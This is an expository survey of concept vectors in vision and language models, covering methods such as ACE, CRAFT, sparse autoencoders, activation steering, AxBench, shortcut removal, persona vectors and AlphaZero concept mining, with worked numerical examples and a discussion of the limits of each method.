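### When one direction is good enough

A single vector can be useful even if it misses part of a concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assume one vector per concept. To find which concepts a prediction depends on, they use these vectors to remove concepts from an image's representation and check whether the prediction changes. An explanation is either a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are removed, or a smallest set whose removal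 changes the prediction.

For some images of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the classifier's answer. Across three classifiers and two datasets, a few short explanations covered a large majority of the images in each group, and they also applied to new images. This suggests that single vectors are useful in practice, because vectors unrelated to the network's computation would be unlikely to give such consistent results. It doesn't show that the vectors capture their concepts completely, since removing half of "harbour" may be enough to change an answer.

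An incomplete vector can mislead most when it is used for removal. In the circle of days, removing the direction (1, 0) sets the first coordinate to zero for every day. The second coordinates remain 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, so a later layer could in principle still tell all seven days apart. An analyst who removed this direction and saw no change in the answer might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the day.

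TCAV has a similar weakness when a concept has variants. Suppose the zebra logit rises along one direction for broad stripes and falls along another for thin ones. A CAV fitted to both kinds mixes the two effects and may score near 0.5, which looks like no effect.

An analyst who suspects that a concept has several variants can fit a separate vector to each and compare them with the single vector on new pictures. If the separate vectors detect the concept clearly better, or have conflicting TCAV scores, reporting the variants separately is safer. Judging by Mikriukov and colleagues' scores, this check is most useful in the middle layers.

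## Can concept vectors be found without labels, and can they change what a model does?

Even a separate vector for each variant of a concept misses anything nobody thought to test. Several methods therefore look for recurring directions in the activations first and name them afterwards. Researchers can also test a direction, whether or not it came from labels, by moving the activations along it and watching how the output changes.

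### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler, Zou and Kim, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that looks for the concepts behind one class at a time. ACE takes about 50 photographs of a class and divides each into patches of similar pixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every patch to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and records the activations in one layer. K-means clustering groups patches with similar activations, and ACE discards those far from their cluster's centre. Finally, ACE uses the patches left in each cluster as concept examples to compute a TCAV score.

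Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images of the class, and 48 contained a jersey.

To check whether the concepts mattered, researchers pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, including "zebra", the network recognised the class in more than 80% of these images. For more than half of the classes, it did so in over 40%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So for many classes, the network could often recognise the class from these concepts without their usual arrangement.

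ACE outputs each concept as a set of image patches without a name. In a test with 30 people, participants correctly picked out the patch that didn't belong in 99% of cases, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. But when they described a concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Saying that the network uses people is a different claim from saying that it uses faces, and we can't tell from the patches which is right. The names that Ghorbani and colleagues print beside their examples, such as "lava" for volcanoes, are their own interpretations.

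### Splitting activations into parts

ACE assigns each patch to a single cluster, even if the patch shows both a saw blade and a pair of jeans. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object to this in *CRAFT*, and to the information ACE loses by discarding outliers. Their method describes each piece of an image as a mixture of concepts.

CRAFT takes the images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts crops from them. It runs the crops through the network and averages each activation map, which gives a matrix A with one row per crop and one column per filter. It then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that minimise

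½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖²

without using any negative numbers. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. This is called non-negative matrix factorization.

Suppose three crops have the activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The concept vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) reproduce all three exactly, since the third is the sum of the two. K-means with two clusters would have to assign the third crop to a single cluster. Because CRAFT allows no negative numbers, one concept cannot cancel out another.

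However, different sets of concept vectors can fit the same activations. If two crops have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit them perfectly, but so do (2, 1) and (1, 2). The analyst also has to choose the number of concepts, and if there are too few, unrelated things have to share a vector.

When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues reason that a network merges the features of a class layer by layer, so the separate parts may be visible only earlier. They also replace TCAV's gradients, which they consider too noisy, with Sobol indices. These measure how much of the output's variation each concept accounts for.

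People name each concept by looking at the image crops where it is most present. For "chain saw", the crops seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. When a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network had learned what people wear to clear snow. This is plausible, but the network may respond to the padded fabric and folds that also appear in crops of ski pants.

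Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's answers, using the procedure that Colin and colleagues had designed for heat maps. CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions in two of three tasks.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT examine one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one large dictionary of directions from the activations for all kinds of input, and researchers use it mostly on language models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the standard version. An encoder turns the activations x into a list of strengths z, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

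z = g(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The function g sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights W, the constants b and the thresholds to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖z‖₀

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds λ for each nonzero strength. Each row of W_dec is a direction in activation space, usually called a feature. The autoencoders in Jørgensen and Hansen's main experiments have about 131,000 features, far more than the number of units in the layer, but only about ten are active at a time.

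In the earlier example of superposition, λ determines whether this loss is lowest for the correct features. A layer with two units represented "dog", "car" and "tree" by directions 120 degrees apart, and a picture of a dog and a car had the activations (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1 for "dog", 1 for "car" and 0 for "tree" rebuild these activations exactly, so the loss is 2λ. Using only one feature leaves an error of at least 0.75, so the loss is at least 0.75 + λ. Using none gives a loss of 1. With λ = 0.1, the lowest losses for two, one and no features are 0.2, 0.85 and 1, so the correct pair is best. With λ = 0.6, they are 1.2, 1.35 and 1, so using no features is best.

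A dictionary of this size has too many features for people to name by hand. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, uses language models to write the descriptions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) observe that these descriptions often refer to particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations with different starting weights. In one large dictionary, only about 30% of the features reappeared across runs. A mined dictionary is therefore one of many possible descriptions of a network rather than a complete list of its concepts.

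### Adding and removing a vector

Researchers can change a concept in a running network by adding its vector v to the activations a:

a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. To remove the concept, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along the vector. If v has length 1, the formula is

a′ = a − (v · a) v

The later layers then process a′ instead of a, and the researchers compare the output with the original.

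Suppose the concept vector v is (0.6, 0.8) and an image has the activations a = (3, 2). Adding 2v gives (4.2, 3.6). The dot product v · a is 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, so removing the concept gives (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72). The dot product with v is now zero, but a layer that ends in ReLU never produces a negative number like −0.72, so the later layers receive a kind of input that never occurred in training.

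One remedy is to set the image's dot product with v to the average for images without the concept, instead of to zero. If that average is 1, we add v back and get (1.56, 0.08), which is a possible output of the layer. The removal still unintentionally affects other concepts. If another concept has the direction (1, 0), its reading falls from 3 to 1.56.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers often fix a feature's strength at a chosen value, which they call clamping. They also keep the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Written out, this amounts to

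a′ = a + (α − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the feature's current strength and d_f is its row of the decoder. Clamping is therefore another way of adding a vector, with an amount that depends on how active the feature already is. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet to a high value, and the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

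### Which vectors work better?

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods of this kind on two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. For each of four layers, they took 500 concept descriptions from Neuronpedia's labels for the features of that layer's sparse autoencoder, so every concept already had a matching feature. The methods that need examples used 144 training texts per concept. A language model wrote some of these to contain the concept, and the rest did not contain it.

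The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, the researchers added the vector while the model answered unrelated requests. A language model then rated the concept's presence, the relevance of the answer and its fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer that scores 0 on any of them therefore gets 0 overall. These are the averages over the four layers:

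| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Labelled vectors detected concepts much better than the features did. Most of the gap closed when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature, so the dictionary often contained a suitable direction that had been given a different name. The detection test is also easy, since counting words did almost as well without using the network.

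The difference of averages and the linear classifier were equally good at detection, but the difference of averages steered more than twice as well. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that a classifier's weights separate examples well without pointing in the concept's direction. Neither steered nearly as well as a simple prompt. Wu and colleagues trained a labelled vector for detection and steering together, and it scored 0.543 for steering, much better than the other two vectors.

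Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues also found little benefit from mined features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained classifiers on 113 datasets, using either a language model's ordinary activations or the strengths of a few autoencoder features. They tested conditions in which the features might have helped, such as scarce data, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. Classifiers that used the features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods didn't reliably improve the results.

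In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen showed that AxBench had underestimated how well the features could steer the model. They named features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

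At several sites, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but not as well as prompting. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench, well above the difference of averages. Random features with Neuronpedia's labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so most of the improvement came from how the features were chosen and named.

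The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and their tags were simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting also scored higher with the tags. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some good steering vectors, but it may not contain one for any given concept. They also needed labelled posts to find these vectors, so the method as a whole isn't label-free.

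For vision models, the evidence is less direct. In the ConEx study, people matched concepts to pictures more accurately when the method started from names than when it found its concepts automatically. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, tested mined vectors by removing them. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision networks and studied why a network treats two images as similar. To measure a concept's importance, they subtracted its contribution from one image's activations, recorded how much the similarity fell, did the same for the other image, and added the two results.

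In one test, each image was a collage of four small pictures. Removing the concepts that two collages shared lowered their cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs, so the mined vectors carried some of what made the images similar. But the researchers used a single picture for each class, such as one particular ship, so each concept was an individual picture. Recognising ships in general would be a harder test. The study also didn't compare the mined vectors with labelled ones.

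### Removing a shortcut from a skin classifier

A network that diagnoses skin cancer may learn to rely on something irrelevant that often appears in pictures of cancer. Pahde and colleagues created such a shortcut by adding a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma photographs in a collection called ISIC2019. They fitted a vector for the timestamp and continued the networks' training with an added penalty,

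(∇h(a) · v)²

where h(a) is the network's output for the activations a. This is the square of TCAV's sensitivity, so training discourages the network from responding to the timestamp's vector in either direction.

The researchers then put a timestamp on every test image. A ResNet-18 without the correction classified 54% of these images correctly. Accuracy rose to 59% with a vector from a support vector machine and to 73% with a pattern-CAV, the difference of averages. But on images without timestamps, the pattern-CAV lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%, which suggests that the penalty also suppressed something useful. The share of the network's relevance that landed on the timestamp fell only from 30% to 28%.

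Pahde and colleagues repeated the experiment with the band-aids that appear in some of the real photographs. The same kind of network scored 84% on clean images and 79% on images with band-aids pasted in, and none of the vectors improved the score on the band-aid images. They point out that the band-aids had little effect on this network in the first place.

Their penalty changes the network's weights. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it and the direct removal of a vector on five datasets that didn't include skin lesions. To remove a vector, they moved every image to the average position of images without the shortcut, as in the example above, and then retrained the later layers. They also tested a method that edits an image until the network's answer flips, and a teacher then decides whether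 the true answer has changed too.

The conditions were difficult. Most of the networks had 800 training images, and only eight showed each combination that broke the shortcut, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark when most smiling faces had a bold one. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, for the datasets with the strongest version of each shortcut:

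| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Vector removed | Sensitivity penalised | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of a follicle | size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

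Removing the vector improved results on all nine dataset versions that Delzer and Bender tried, though it helped little with gender. They consider gender the most complex of these shortcuts because it combines many features of a face, and eight images may be too few to find its direction. The method that used edited images usually did best, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked.

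The results depended heavily on the layer. The best layer differed between the two versions of the "blond" task, and the researchers couldn't have predicted either one. They had to choose the settings using only two validation images for each rare combination, so they sometimes picked a poor version of the correction over a better one.

Delzer and Bender also tried to find the shortcuts without labels, by clustering heat maps of the networks' decisions. This worked well for the squares. For the "blond" task, the clustering often grouped faces by background colour instead of by gender. The network may have used the background, since its colour could have correlated with hair colour in such a small sample. An unlabelled search can find a shortcut other than the one the analyst is worried about, and someone still has to work out what it is.

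### Changing a language model's character

A concept vector can also represent a behavioral trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. Given only a trait's name and description, a language model writes questions and pairs of opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The trait's vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two sets of answers.

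Chen and colleagues tested the vectors on two open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Adding a vector while the model was answering strengthened the corresponding trait, and subtracting the vector weakened it, but strong subtraction also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

They had more success adding the "malice" vector while training a model on data that would normally make it more malicious, then removing the vector afterwards. The finished model was less malicious than one trained without the vector, and it kept more of its general ability. Their explanation is that the added vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it.

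Because the vectors come from answers the model gave under instruction, a "malice" vector might represent playing a villain rather than one of the model's own traits. The researchers have some evidence against this. When training changed a model's character without such instructions, its activations shifted along the matching vector, and the shift tended to be larger when the trait was stronger.

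### Teaching chess players what a machine knows

The methods described so far rely on people to label each direction. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Been Kim and colleagues tried to find concept vectors without these labels in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, first published in 2023. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

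Their examples came from AlphaZero's own search. In positions where the search clearly preferred one line of play to another, they looked for a vector v with

v · a₊ > v · a₋

where a₊ and a₋ are the network's activations along the better and the worse line. They favoured vectors with few nonzero weights. The labels "better" and "worse" come from the machine, so nobody has to name or even notice the concept first.

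They then filtered the vectors in two ways. To find concepts that might be new to people, they checked whether a vector was easier to build from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. To find concepts that can be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on a few positions that illustrate the concept, and tested whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

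In the final test, four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then solved new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's preferred move more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

This is encouraging evidence that examples alone can convey a mined concept to an expert. But the study was small and had no control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters may also have learned a different concept from the one the vector represents, since a different idea could lead to the same moves.

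### What an intervention leaves unsettled

An intervention shows how a model behaves after a substantial change to its activations, which a classifier's accuracy and a TCAV score do not. If adding a vector makes a model flatter its users, the later layers respond to that direction.

However, a response to an added vector doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because the change may be far larger than any that occurs in ordinary use. Removing the vector is a better test, but it may have no effect on one input even if the model relies on the direction for others. Suppose a model's score for "dog" is the larger of two activations, one for ears and one for a tail. If both are 3, removing "ears" leaves the score at 3, although the model would depend on the ears if the tail were hidden.

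Interventions also have side effects. In AxBench, larger steering vectors made the model's answers less relevant to the request, whichever method had produced the vector. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. A model that stops showing some behaviour after steering may have become worse at everything. Roberts and colleagues found that subtracting a concept from the activations disturbed them less than blacking out or blurring part of the picture did, but both of those methods are crude.

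A vector can also have the intended effect even if its label is wrong. A "flattery" vector might make answers more positive in general, and a judge looking only for flattery would count this as success. Judges can also miss a concept that is present, as when Jørgensen and Hansen saw steered texts that matched the concept but scored zero.

Two comparisons help with these problems. The first is to add random vectors of the same length, which shows how much of the effect any disturbance would produce. The second is to add vectors for related concepts. If a "cheerful" vector makes a model flatter its users as much as the "flattery" vector does, "flattery" is too narrow a name for what the intervention changed.
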